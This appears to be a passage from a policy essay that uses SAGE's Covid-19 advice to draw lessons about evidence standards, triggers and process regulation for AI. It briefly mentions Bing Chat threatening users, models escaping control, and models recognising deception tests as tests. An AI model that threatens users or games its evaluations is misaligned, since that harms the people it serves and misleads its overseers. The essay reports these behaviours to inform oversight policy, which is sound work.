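A minister who hears that experts have reached no consensus can prepare for several outcomes or use the disagreement as a reason to do nothing. Advisers can make doing nothing harder to defend by also reporting how long they expect the disagreement to last and what would end it. By 25 February 2020, SAGE expected more modelling to change little in the short term, so waiting for the modellers to become more certain was unlikely to help much, and the epidemic was growing.

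Bodies that report on AI could do the same. The International AI Safety Report describes four scenarios for 2030, and it would help to know which observations in 2027 would rule one out. A minister can reasonably wait six months if specialists expect to learn by then whether a test for deception works. But if specialists expect to keep disagreeing until a disaster either happens or doesn't, their disagreement is a poor reason for delay.

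Covid-19 is an imperfect guide to AI. Britain could watch Italy, which SAGE thought was four or five weeks ahead in its epidemic, but no country offers the others a similar early warning about losing control of AI. Waiting also ended badly with Covid-19, and someone who studied a government that took drastic measures against a threat that never arrived would probably draw a different lesson. So the case supports telling ministers what harm would come from waiting too long and from acting needlessly, but it doesn't show that they should always act early.

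### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Opponents of an AI law often say that the evidence isn't strong enough. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in the essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard.

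In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that governments that set too high a standard of evidence will systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about openly prejudiced answers than about subtle bias. And a danger that has never materialised leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

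They add that scientific proof is the wrong standard for deciding when to act. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign of denial and later regretted it. Green called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" goes too far, since some demands for proof have stopped governments from doing foolish things. But scientific standards are slow by design. A journal usually loses little by waiting a year for a better experiment, so scientists can insist on strong evidence before they accept a claim. A government that adopts their standard also assumes that waiting does little harm. This is the problem of inductive risk again, with the harm done by delay counted among the consequences of error.

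Casper and colleagues are less convincing about motives. They print three quotations asking for more evidence, one about AI, one about tobacco and one about climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations sound alike, but an honest scientist facing a false alarm would ask for more evidence in the same way. They also say that five of the essay's 17 authors had undisclosed for-profit affiliations. The essay now carries a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should know about such ties, and Merton's norm of disinterestedness explains why, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong. Casper and colleagues were answering the 2024 essay, and Bommasani and 19 co-authors returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025.

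The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule that packets must list nutrition facts is about process. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals, such as registering advanced models with the government, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 Britain, Canada and the United States had each fully met only one of them, by setting up a government AI institute.

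This makes the evidence dilemma less severe. A government that requires companies to report incidents loses fairly little if AI turns out to be safe, and learns a lot if it doesn't. The two sides are also closer than their rhetoric suggests. Both would allow governments to require stronger evidence for rules that commit them heavily. The 2024 essay also called for a registry and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Casper and Bommasani both helped to write the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report. The Owls would probably report broad agreement that governments need more evidence, and disagreement about what governments should do in the meantime.

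Process rules won't produce much evidence if companies can decide what outsiders may repeat. In autumn 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America reports an estimate that AI might be doubling the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. One of the 15 goals would address this by giving governments the full documents and the public a redacted version.

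The 15 goals also postpone the hardest decisions. Once the incident reports come in, a government still has to decide whether they justify a ban, and companies can still say the evidence is too weak.

### Updates, ranges and triggers

Updating old evidence more often helps only if somebody has new measurements and the government is willing to act on them. SAGE met about every three and a half days and still gave a doubling time that was probably too long. The International AI Safety Report's two key updates in autumn 2025 were a good start. Since thorough reviews take months, its writers could revise just the few findings that a decision depends on, such as whether current models have the abilities they would need to escape control.

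Ranges would have helped in 2020. If SAGE had said that cases might be doubling every three to six days, ministers could have seen that the short end left them almost no time. But a range also lets a minister choose whichever end suits the policy. Advisers can make this harder by saying what would follow from planning for each end and being wrong, so that ministers can't later claim they weren't warned. The government would have closed schools too early if it had planned for three days and the truth was six, and it might have run out of hospital beds if it had planned for six and the truth was three. Ministers would still have to decide which mistake was worse.

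Bengio reported in the 2025 edition that governments and companies were developing two kinds of scheme that might ease the dilemma. One sets out in advance which safeguards new evidence of a risk will trigger. The other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, so a lack of evidence delays the release rather than the regulation.

SAGE tried the first kind on 18 February 2020, when it recommended "trigger points", based on surveillance data, for deciding when contact tracing was no longer working. Evans found no discussion in the minutes of whether the data would arrive in time. By 13 March the figures modellers used were five to seven days old. If infections were doubling every three days, there were already three to five times as many as the data showed.

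AI triggers can fail in a similar way. Suppose a government had decided to require extra safeguards once a model's time horizon passed 40 hours. In March 2026 METR's best estimate for the leading model was about 12 hours, but the true figure could have been above 40, so nobody could have said whether the model had passed the threshold. Basing the trigger on the top of the estimate's range would be safer, as would requiring safeguards whenever evaluators can't rule out a dangerous ability, which several companies did over biological weapons in 2025. Either rule would cause more false alarms, and how many to accept is a question for the political phase.

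A government that prefers to wait could announce which evidence it is waiting for, when it expects to have it, and what it will do if the evidence hasn't arrived by then. For example, it might give evaluators until June to find a test for deception that models can't recognize as a test, and require outside monitoring of the most capable models if the evaluators fail. Companies would then have a reason to help the evaluators, since they could no longer delay action by keeping the question open.
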